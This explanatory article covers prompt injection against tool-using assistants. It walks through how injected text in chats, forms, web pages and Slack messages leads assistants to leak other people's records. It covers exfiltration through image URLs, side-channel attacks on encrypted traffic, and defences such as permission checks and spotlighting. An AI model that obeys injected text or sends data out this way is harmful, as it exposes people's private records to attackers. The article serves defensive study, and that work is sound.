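# How prompt injection leaks other users' data from AI assistants, and why encrypted connections do not prevent it

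## Shared assistants, their tools and whose data they hold

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. The attacker supplies text that makes the model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. If the model can only chat, the result is usually no worse than an odd reply. But many organisations now run deployed assistants, which are language models in live use that answer people and can also act, such as by looking up an order, reading a mailbox or moving a booking. Such an assistant may have access to records about thousands of people, and an attacker who can steer it may obtain some of those records, even when TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind HTTPS) encrypts every connection.

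The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and security practitioners now treat the problem as the leading risk of large language models. Hundreds of specialists contributed to the latest list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, OWASP (2026), which ranks prompt injection first for the third year running and the disclosure of sensitive information second. The ranking rests more on professional judgement than on a count of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded cases alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean examples reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because the threat is smaller than practitioners believe.

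### One request, step by step

Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website. Patients log in and ask about appointments and prescriptions.

The clinic's developers write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The instructions are to be courteous, answer questions about appointments, and discuss only the records of the patient in the conversation. The developers also describe the tools the model may use, including one that looks up a patient's file by patient number. This design is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes, among its opening examples, a tool that fetches account details for a given user ID.

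A patient, Anna, asks when her next appointment is. The clinic's software combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and Anna's message, and sends them to the model. The model cannot open the database. It can only write a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the lookup tool and gives Anna's patient number. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The clinic's software reads the tool call, queries the database and gets back Anna's file. It then sends the model a second request containing the original messages, the tool call and the file. This time the model answers that the appointment is on Thursday at ten. If it had needed something else, it could have written another tool call, and the software would have repeated these steps.

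Anna sees one line of text, but the lookup returned her entire file to the model, including her phone number, her medication and the notes from her last visit. The query ran with the clinic's permissions, not Anna's, so a tool call with a different patient number would also succeed unless the clinic's software adds its own check.

### One sequence of tokens

A model's context window is everything it reads when it produces its next output. In Anna's case, that means the system prompt, the tool descriptions, her question, the tool call and her file. The model receives all of this as tokens, the smallest units it processes, which can be characters, parts of words or whole words (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Privacy*). From a sequence of tokens t₁ … tₙ, the network estimates a probability for each candidate for the next token, tₙ₊₁ (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025, *LLM Security*).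 The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the text is complete. The network's only input is the sequence so far, with no separate slot for instructions.

Chat software gives the sequence some structure with special marker tokens that show where a message begins and who wrote it. But Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its open gpt-oss models, token number 200006 opens each message, followed by the author's role and then the content. A worked example about the weather has the system message, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question, the tool call and the returned reading one after another in a single string. Anna's file would be in a string like that, some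 way after the rule about whose records the model may discuss.

The roles are ranked. In OpenAI's format, system messages have the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. But the model must apply this ranking itself, as it was trained to, and vendors label messages differently. For tools that the customer runs, Anthropic's format returns the results inside a user message.

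*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well the labels hold inside a model, using simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations to detect which role label a stretch of text carried. When text read like a user's message but was labeled as a tool result, the classifiers gave a probability of roughly 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model, that it was a tool result. If the labels held, that probability would have been close to 100 percent. This suggests that the models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

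Older technologies had a similar flaw, and engineers removed it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gives the example of the telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024). Voices and control signals once shared a line, so a caller who could whistle the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers now use parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command.

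David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that it is dangerous to expect a third repair of this kind. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a designer can keep the two separate. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such built-in distinction, although methods such as marking the data sections or training the model to favour certain instructions try to add one. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The measurements by Ye and colleagues support this forecast for the models they examined, but do not prove it, because they show that training has so far failed to produce a firm boundary, not that no training could.

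### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the assistant types the injected text. At the clinic, this would be a logged-in patient trying to get the model to disregard the rule about other people's records. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the assistant reads later, such as an email, a registration form or a web page. In David C's example, a job candidate with no access to the recruiter's assistant hides an instruction in a CV. When the assistant reads the CV to score it, the instruction changes the score.

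People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which aims to get forbidden content out of a model, such as directions for making a drug. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained about this confusion. By his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an injection needs an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* instead treats jailbreaking as a goal and injection as a method that can serve that goal or others. The categories overlap, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role.

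A model can refuse every request for dangerous content and still give Anna's patient file to a stranger. Such files are ordinary material in a clinic and contain no forbidden wording, so whether an answer that includes one is a leak depends on who receives it.

### Three ways to reach someone else's records

The simplest way to get another patient's record is to ask the assistant for it. A malicious patient logs in to the clinic's assistant under their own name and uses direct injection to make the model write a lookup for another patient. The software runs the lookup because the clinic's access covers every file, and the record appears in the attacker's chat window. In a public contest in spring 2025, assistants disclosed another patient's records. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate powers induces it to use them. Developers can repair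 the classical version of this fault, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should plan for the confusion and limit the harm it can cause.

An attacker can also leave text where a victim's assistant will read it. Suppose the text is in a new patient's registration form, and a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the day's forms. The assistant then reads the attacker's text in the session of someone who is allowed to open any file in the clinic. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the assistant has to send the data out, perhaps in a message or a request to a website. Moving data to a person or place not entitled to it is called exfiltration. The same approach threatens data that the assistant has stored about the victim. Du and colleagues point to the long-term memory features of commercial chatbots, which keep details such as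 a user's location and occupation between sessions, and cite demonstrations that used injected text to extract those details.

Data can also leak because several accounts share memory, storage or a service. A customer whose data should stay separate on such a service is called a tenant, and the separation can fail without any injected text. Du and colleagues describe research on caches, which store the results of earlier processing so that a provider can answer later requests faster. When different users share a cache, the speed of a reply can reveal something about what other people have typed. In a simpler case, users shared ChatGPT conversations through links meant for particular readers, but search engines could find the links. Deleting a conversation from the user's history left its public link in place. OpenAI responded by giving users control over whether their chats appear in search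 results.

Some disclosures happen without an attacker. Du and colleagues imagine an assistant that drafts an email to a man's manager and mentions that he is talking to other companies about a job. A defence that looks only for hostile text would let that email through.

### Rules in the prompt and checks in software

The clinic's system prompt tells the model to discuss only the records of the patient in the conversation. The model processes this rule as tokens, like any other text, and the rule makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. It usually works, but it is not guaranteed to. OpenAI's notes on the gpt-oss format make the same point about the layout of an answer. Describing the layout in the prompt will "only influence the model's behavior", so a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the layout separately while the model is generating its tokens.

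An enforced check is code that runs regardless of what the model writes. The clinic's software could compare the patient number in each tool call with that of the logged-in patient, and reject the call if they differ. Alternatively, the software could supply the patient number itself. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already knows, and gives the example of a refund tool that doesn't take an order number as an input because the code supplies it. Similarly, the clinic's lookup tool would take no patient number from the model, and the software would read it from the login. Injected text might still affect the wording of Anna's answer, but it could not change which patient's file the tool returns.

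The check has to test whether the user is allowed to see the requested data. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes tool calls match the format the developer has defined, but a request for another user's file can match that format too. A safety filter, which tries to block harmful inputs, outputs or tool calls, may also run as separate software, but many filters judge whether text looks hostile instead of checking the user's permission. David C is wary of filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack.

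The receptionist is a harder case than Anna, because the job requires access to many files and checking file requests against the login would reject nothing. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The assistant could then summarise a stranger's registration form but could not open anyone else's file while doing so. This would also prevent it from matching the form against existing records, which a receptionist may well want. OWASP similarly advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict both what the model may do and where its outputs can go.

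### Counting successful attacks

Researchers compare defences by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. The figure means little unless readers know how the researchers defined an attempt and a success.

Ye and colleagues gave an assistant a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets, and hid an instruction in the page. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant uploaded the file to a remote server, which is a stricter test than counting a tool call that other software might have blocked. In a series of 100 attacks, standard injections succeeded 26 percent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 0 to 2 percent of the time against the other models. A stronger attack that the researchers designed succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time against every model, so the low rates reflected the weakness of the standard injections as much as the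 models' resistance.

Whether success is counted per attempt or per attacker can matter even more. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and an attacker makes 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Real attempts are seldom independent. Someone who learns from each failure will tend to do better than the formula predicts, and someone who keeps sending the same failed text may do worse. Still, the arithmetic helps to explain a result that Ye and colleagues cite from earlier work, in which human attackers reached success rates of 100 percent against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. A benchmark that tries each attack once doesn't measure how often a person would succeed by continuing until one works. Neither the per-attempt nor the per-attacker rate measures how much data leaks,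 and one success may expose anything from a single appointment to the whole patient database.

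## Why encrypted connections do not stop the leak

Even if every connection in the clinic's system uses TLS and TLS works as designed, a malicious patient can still log in, inject text and read Anna's file.

TLS protects data as it travels between two endpoints, the programs at either end of a connection. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, Rescorla's standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in July 2026, lists the properties the protocol should provide even against an attacker who controls the whole network. Only the endpoints can see the data (confidentiality), nobody can alter it on the way without detection (integrity), and the client can verify which server it has reached (authentication).

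The two programs begin with a handshake, in which they agree on secret keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. They then divide the traffic into records and encrypt each one. The client can also prove its identity with a certificate, but this is optional, and most websites instead have people log in through the encrypted channel. Either method can establish who is connecting, but not which data that person may see.

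### Following one leak

The attacker's browser checks the clinic's certificate, agrees on keys with the server and sends a message containing injected text. Someone listening on the network sees only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the message. The clinic's server must decrypt the message to process it.

The clinic's software then sends its request to the model. If another company hosts the model, the request crosses the internet on a second TLS connection, and the host decrypts it on arrival. The model reads the request as plaintext (unencrypted text), and its tool call containing Anna's patient number returns to the clinic over the same connection.

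The software queries the database over a third TLS connection. The clinic's account is allowed to open any file, so the database returns Anna's file, and the model copies it into its answer.

That answer goes back to the attacker over the first connection. The attacker is an endpoint of that connection, so the attacker's browser has the keys to decrypt the answer, having agreed on them with the server. Encryption prevents third parties from reading the file in transit, and integrity protection ensures that the attacker receives an accurate copy. The fault is in the software between the connections, which fetched one patient's file for another patient without checking permissions.

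In the indirect attack through the registration form, the assistant may send the data to a website that the attacker runs, and that connection can also use TLS. The attacker's site can have a valid certificate, because certificates verify control of a domain name, not the owner's intentions.

### The compiler with two masters

The clinic's software is a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators let it write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for debugging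 output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy considers having the compiler reject certain file names but finds no rule that works, because some customers had good reasons to write to other directories, and a list of forbidden names would need revision whenever someone added a sensitive file. The output code was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

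According to Hardy, the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", with no way to keep the two authorities apart. The clinic's software has the same problem because its queries carry the clinic's authority no matter who prompted them.

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy prefers capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. The security company Semgrep, in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), recommends capabilities for AI agents too. At the clinic, a lookup tool that takes the patient number from the login comes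 close to this design.

Unlike a language model, Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, so a programmer could work out which write was for the customer and which was for the company. A model's tool calls have no fixed purpose, so injected text could direct a receptionist's assistant to misuse the many capabilities it legitimately holds.

### What a network monitor can see

Encryption can also hide the leak from the organisation it affects. Many companies monitor outgoing traffic for signs of stolen data. When an assistant sends a record out over TLS, network monitoring shows an address and the sizes and timing of the packets (the units in which networks carry data), but not the record.

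Those traces can help identify which AI agent produced the encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI agents that staff run without approval, describes research that did this with an F1 score of 0.866, where the maximum is 1 and both false alarms and misses lower the score. But this kind of monitoring needs a capture point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. It also produces only a probability and does not identify the user or program responsible. Even if it detected that the clinic's assistant was active, it would not show whether the assistant was sending a patient their own file or someone else's.

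A company can route its traffic through a proxy that decrypts and inspects it, but the proxy then becomes another endpoint where an intruder could find plaintext. The clinic could instead have its own software record each tool call and who was logged in at the time, because that software handles the calls before encryption.

### Encrypting more of the path

Encryption at rest stores data as ciphertext, so a thief who takes a disk or a backup tape from the clinic can't read it without the key. But the database has to decrypt a file to answer a valid query, and the query for Anna's file passed the database's checks. The clinic could give every file its own key and release that key only when the patient it belongs to logs in. This would stop the malicious patient, because the rule for releasing keys would act as a permission check.

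End-to-end encryption goes further than TLS by preventing the company that carries a message from reading it. On an ordinary messaging service, TLS protects each message between the sender and the company's server, and again between the server and the recipient, but the server can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) stress that this guarantee is so strong that an outsider who knows a message's length should be unable to guess anything about its content, even its first letter, appreciably better than chance.

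An assistant that summarises end-to-end encrypted messages needs their plaintext. Knodel and colleagues recommend processing it on the user's own device where possible. If it is processed elsewhere, they say that no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and that the system should use a person's content only to fulfil that person's requests. They also consider training shared AI models on encrypted messages incompatible with end-to-end encryption, and want assistant features in encrypted messaging services to be off by default.

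Prompt injection can make an assistant break the rule about fulfilling only the user's requests without breaking the encryption. The attacker sends the victim an ordinary message containing injected text. The victim's phone is the intended recipient, so it decrypts the message, and the assistant on the phone reads it. If the assistant then sends the attacker material from another conversation, it has used the victim's content to fulfil the attacker's request. Running the model on the phone keeps the messages away from the messaging company, but an assistant that can send messages can still disclose them. The company also can't scan for injected text on its servers, because it can't read the messages.

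Confidential computing is meant to keep data private on somebody else's machine. The processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read, and it can give a remote user evidence of which program is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing use protected servers to run AI features without giving either company access to users' content. These systems defend against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host machine.

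Inside the protected area, however, the model still works on plaintext. The approved program keeps running during a prompt injection, so the evidence sent to the user can still confirm that it is running. The injected text arrives as ordinary input, and the answer leaves as ordinary output. If the service handles each person's request separately and keeps nothing afterwards, a malicious user may find no one else's data to steal, but that protection comes from limiting which data the model can reach. If the clinic moved its assistant into such hardware and left the database account unchanged, the attacker could still get Anna's file.

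### Reading the size and timing of packets

TLS is still necessary. Without it, anyone on the same Wi-Fi network as Anna could read her medical notes as they arrived. Its integrity protection also stops an attacker on the network from adding injected text to a web page on its way to an assistant.

TLS does not hide the length of the data, as Rescorla says in the standard, although endpoints can add padding to obscure it. This matters for chatbots because they usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An encrypted record is as long as its plaintext plus a roughly constant amount, so an eavesdropper can learn something about the conversation from a series of record sizes. This kind of leak, through a by-product of a system's operation, is called a side channel. It requires no prompt injection, but the attacker has to watch the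 network, whereas the malicious patient at the clinic needs only a login.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed how much those sizes can reveal. When a service sends one token at a time, the sizes give the number of characters in each token, but many sentences can fit the same lengths. There are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a … and a …" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. To narrow the choice, the researchers trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into sentences, using the preceding sentence and the chatbot's usual phrasing as clues. They accurately reconstructed 29 percent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 percent. Of the 16 services they examined, 11 were vulnerable, including products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models for other companies, worked with the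 researchers and introduced a fix that adds random padding.

Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths but may still leave the topic recognisable. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this on 28 models from major providers. The researchers asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each version 100 times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For many models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

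The researchers also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise caution about these projections, and the sample size is a good reason for it. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3/11,716, or about 1 in 3,900 (the upper 95 percent confidence bound). At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce two or three false alarms and at most one correct alarm. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but it can't establish that mass surveillance would work without false alarms.

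McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. The main results all predate these fixes. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random length to each streamed piece of text, and Microsoft adopted the same method for the models it hosts.

Measured on the same scale as before, the defences made only a modest difference to the models chosen for the summary comparison:

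| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers chose these examples because the defences worked poorly on them. For most of the other models tested, grouping five or more tokens together removed most of the risk. Adding fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

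In its blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft judges that padding has weakened the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk on its own service. The score of 92.9 percent does not necessarily contradict this, because nearly half the conversations in the main experiment were about money laundering, and a score from such a mixture is a poor guide to finding one conversation in 10,000. However, Microsoft was assessing its own repair, and the researchers found that more training data made the attack stronger. iTnews, in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

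In September 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, using 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Its classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and the type of prompt with 76.7 percent accuracy. Guessing among the six prompt types would be right about 17 percent of the time. The researchers ran the models on their own server, without the commercial fixes, so these figures show how much undefended traffic reveals.

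A provider that pads its traffic may not protect a business like the clinic. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large vendors host themselves. When another company builds a website on a vendor's model, the vendor's padding or grouping covers only the connection between the vendor and that company. The company's server then streams the answer to the visitor over a new connection, often one token at a time.

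Zhang and colleagues measured the difference using questions built from medical records, each belonging to one of ten categories. Their classifier chose the right category 73 percent of the time from traffic sent directly by OpenAI's GPT-4o service, and 92 percent of the time from the traffic of a chatbot website built on a GPT model. These tests favour the attacker, who knows the ten possible categories and can collect practice data from the same application. Still, a clinic that streams its assistant's answers would have to pad or group them on its own website, whatever its model provider does.

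## 2022 to 2024: injected text first carries private data out

The earliest prompt injections made a model ignore its instructions, and usually did no further damage. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was told to translate a sentence and instead followed an instruction inside it. The model did this even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

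The next day, 12 September, Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) named the problem after SQL injection. Willison hoped OpenAI would offer an equivalent of parameterised queries, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. The security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day.

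At this stage, the only secret an attacker could usually reach was the developer's prompt. When a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, people soon made it recite its instructions and post absurd threats. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot had no access to private records.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks worked. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and added short handwritten attacks to the user's input. Some attacks tried to make the model print a sentence the attacker had chosen, and others tried to make it print the developer's prompt. The newest and most capable version of GPT-3 in the test printed one hostile sentence in 58.6 percent of attempts and a harmless one in 70 percent. The four older or smaller versions printed the hostile sentence in only 13.8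 to 30.5 percent of attempts.

The most effective attack on the developer's prompt succeeded 23.6 percent of the time and the least effective 2.9 percent, though they differed by only a few words. A developer who tested only the least effective one would have thought the prompt nearly safe.

### Attacks through retrieved content

By early 2023 companies were connecting models to search engines and mailboxes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker therefore no longer needed access to the chat, and they named this threat indirect prompt injection.

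The researchers first tested injected text on a mock assistant, built on GPT-4 and an older model, that could search, open web addresses, handle email, look up contacts and save notes. They prepared all the content, and the tools were not connected to real systems. In one test, an email containing injected text made the assistant forward that text to the user's contacts. In another, the assistant saved injected text in its notes, and the text took effect again when the assistant read them in a later session.

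The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They put the injected text in pages on their own computers so that nobody else would come across it. In the data theft test, the text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name but did not script the conversation. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the journalist's work and pen name, and later offered a link that would have carried the name to the attacker.

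Bing Chat's safety filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak. The filter checked only what the user typed, so the same text got through when it arrived in a web page.

Greshake and colleagues showed individual conversations and did not measure how often the attacks worked. In the Bing Chat test, the victim had to volunteer the name. On GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, their injections were much less effective inside larger programs. But the experiments established that the attacker and the user could be different people, which put the user's data at risk as well as the developer's prompt.

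### How an address carries data out

In many of the early indirect attacks, the data travelled out in a web address.

A web address names a server and can also hold other text, such as the words of a search. Opening the address sends that text to the server, which can record it. So if injected text makes a model write an address on the attacker's server that includes part of a private record, a request for that address delivers that part to the attacker. The victim has to click a link, but the chat program requests an image's address automatically to display the picture, so the data may leave as soon as the answer appears. Some messaging platforms also open links automatically to show a preview. HTTPS prevents a network monitor from reading the part of the address that holds the data.

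Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records these leaks and their fixes in many products. Mistral restricted images in its Le Chat assistant after researchers demonstrated a leak in 2024, and Anthropic fixed a similar fault in Claude's iOS app that December, but xAI closed a researcher's reports about its Grok assistant as "Informational". In May 2025 a researcher showed that text hidden in a public software project could make GitLab's assistant, Duo, read a private code change and send it out in an image address. GitLab then allowed links and images to point only to trusted domains.

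A website can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The browser enforces this policy even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. However, the policy prevents leaks only if every listed domain is safe, and some later leaks from workplace assistants went through domains that the vendor had approved.

### ChatGPT and the choice of address

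Assistants that open web pages themselves need a different restriction, because the request doesn't come from the user's browser. In 2024, ChatGPT opened an address only if it appeared in full in the prompt. This stopped the model from composing a new address with private data in it.

*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed that the rule was too narrow because it controlled only what an address could contain. The model could still choose which permitted address to open based on private information, and the attacker could see which request reached their server. In the demonstration, a user pasted in a long piece of code that contained injected text, and the attacker learned the user's age to within about ten years. ChatGPT displayed a notice that it had opened an address, but only after it had sent the request.

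This kind of leak is slow because a choice among n addresses conveys at most log₂ n bits. One request can reveal a small fact about a person but not a document. Schwartzman was more worried about ChatGPT's new memory feature. One injection could make ChatGPT save a certain kind of personal detail whenever the user mentioned it, and a second injection weeks later could extract the saved details.

Schwartzman reported the fault through OpenAI's disclosure programme, which classed it as not applicable. MITRE, which helps maintain the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, declined to list it because customers do not control the software. The Japanese agency IPA said that OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from acting. Schwartzman recommended that ChatGPT stop opening addresses supplied in prompts, or at least ask the user first.

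Anthropic later adopted a similar rule for its chat assistant, Claude. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with one exception: it could also follow links in pages it had already opened. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had used this exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception.

### Slack AI, August 2024

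In the Slack AI case, injected text reached data in a channel that the attacker could not open. Slack is a workplace messaging service. Slack AI answers questions by searching messages in the private channels of the person asking and in every public channel in the workspace, including ones that person has never joined.

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test of such an attack. A user stored an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, posted injected text in a public channel. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, its search brought both messages into one context window. The assistant's answer included a link to the attacker's site with the key in the link's address, and clicking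 it sent the key to the attacker.

Slack's permission check worked in that the assistant retrieved only messages the user was allowed to read. The fault came afterwards, when a stranger's message influenced an answer built from a private message and the software displayed a link to an outside site. The answer cited the private channel but not the attacker's, so the user had little chance of tracing the problem.

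PromptArmor reported the fault on 14 August 2024. That day Slack AI also began to include uploaded files in its answers, and PromptArmor thought injected text in a document would probably work too, but had not tested this. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all members can search public channels, adding, "This is intended behavior." Slack's explanation applied to the attacker's message, but the key had been in a private channel. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

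PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". SC Media noted in *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* that Slack did not directly confirm that the patched issue was the one PromptArmor had described, although the dates match.

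The attack needed an account in the workspace and a click from the victim, so Slack had some reason to call the circumstances limited. Slack's statement that it had no evidence of misuse is less reassuring, because it came only a day after the report became public and an attack that leaves its source out of the citations is hard to find afterwards.

### Copying documents out of a retrieval system

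Slack AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the context window along with the user's question. The user normally sees only the model's answer. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a user could use direct injection to make the model repeat the passages word for word.

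The researchers tested ten open models on 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They told the models to repeat the retrieved text and measured how closely the output matched it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect copy. Nine of the ten models scored above 70, and the highest score was 99. Where the researchers could compare a model before and after training to follow instructions, which makes a model useful as an assistant, that training raised the score by about 66 points on average.

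Qi and colleagues then tested 25 randomly chosen GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding instructions and uploading documents. The GPTs covered fields including law, finance and medicine. All 25 disclosed text from their documents, 17 after one query and eight after two. If the sample was representative, the share of vulnerable GPTs was very probably above 88 percent (the lower 95 percent confidence bound for 25 successes in 25 trials).

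In a further test, they sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs. They recovered 41 percent of a 77,000-word book from one and 3 percent of the 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection from the other, or about 32,000 and 50,000 words respectively. The percentage was lower for Wikipedia because the collection had more text than 100 queries could cover, not because it was better defended. The recovered share was still rising as the queries continued.

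The researchers tried two mitigations on another open model, Llama 3 8B:

| Mitigation | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| An instruction not to repeat the passages | 87.6% |
| A change to how the model processes position in the text | 58.0% |
| Both | 52.3% |

The instruction made almost no difference. The change in processing made the model treat the documents and the user's query as one group, separate from the system prompt. This helped much more, but over half of the text still leaked.

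The documents in these tests belonged to whoever had built the system, and Qi and colleagues note that many such collections hold public material. The danger to other people depends on what the collection contains. If the clinic searched all its patients' letters for every question, a patient could ask the assistant to repeat letters about somebody else, unless the software limited the search to the logged-in patient's letters.

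### Marking untrusted text

The first defences tried to help the model tell instructions from data, which its input does not separate. One approach was to mark untrusted text by changing how it looks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

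Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text. It roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers advised against it because an attacker who learned the symbols could imitate them. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, this cut the attack success rate from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent, and when it answered questions about them, the rate fell to 8 percent. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code that the model has to decode. It cut the rate to 0 percent for summaries and 1.8 percent for question answering, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread the encoded text and did much worse at its ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

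Hines and colleagues measured these rates on 1,000 synthetic documents. Every attack was a variation on making the model reply with a single keyword. Success is easy to check this way, but it is a poor test of whether an assistant will leak a user's emails. The attacks were also not designed to get around the defence.

Google's researchers adapted spotlighting for Gemini and questioned the explanation for its success. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly because the inserted marks broke up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the marks helped partly by garbling the attack, not by showing the model where the text came from, and there is less reason to expect them to work against attacks worded differently.

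### Training a model to rank its instructions

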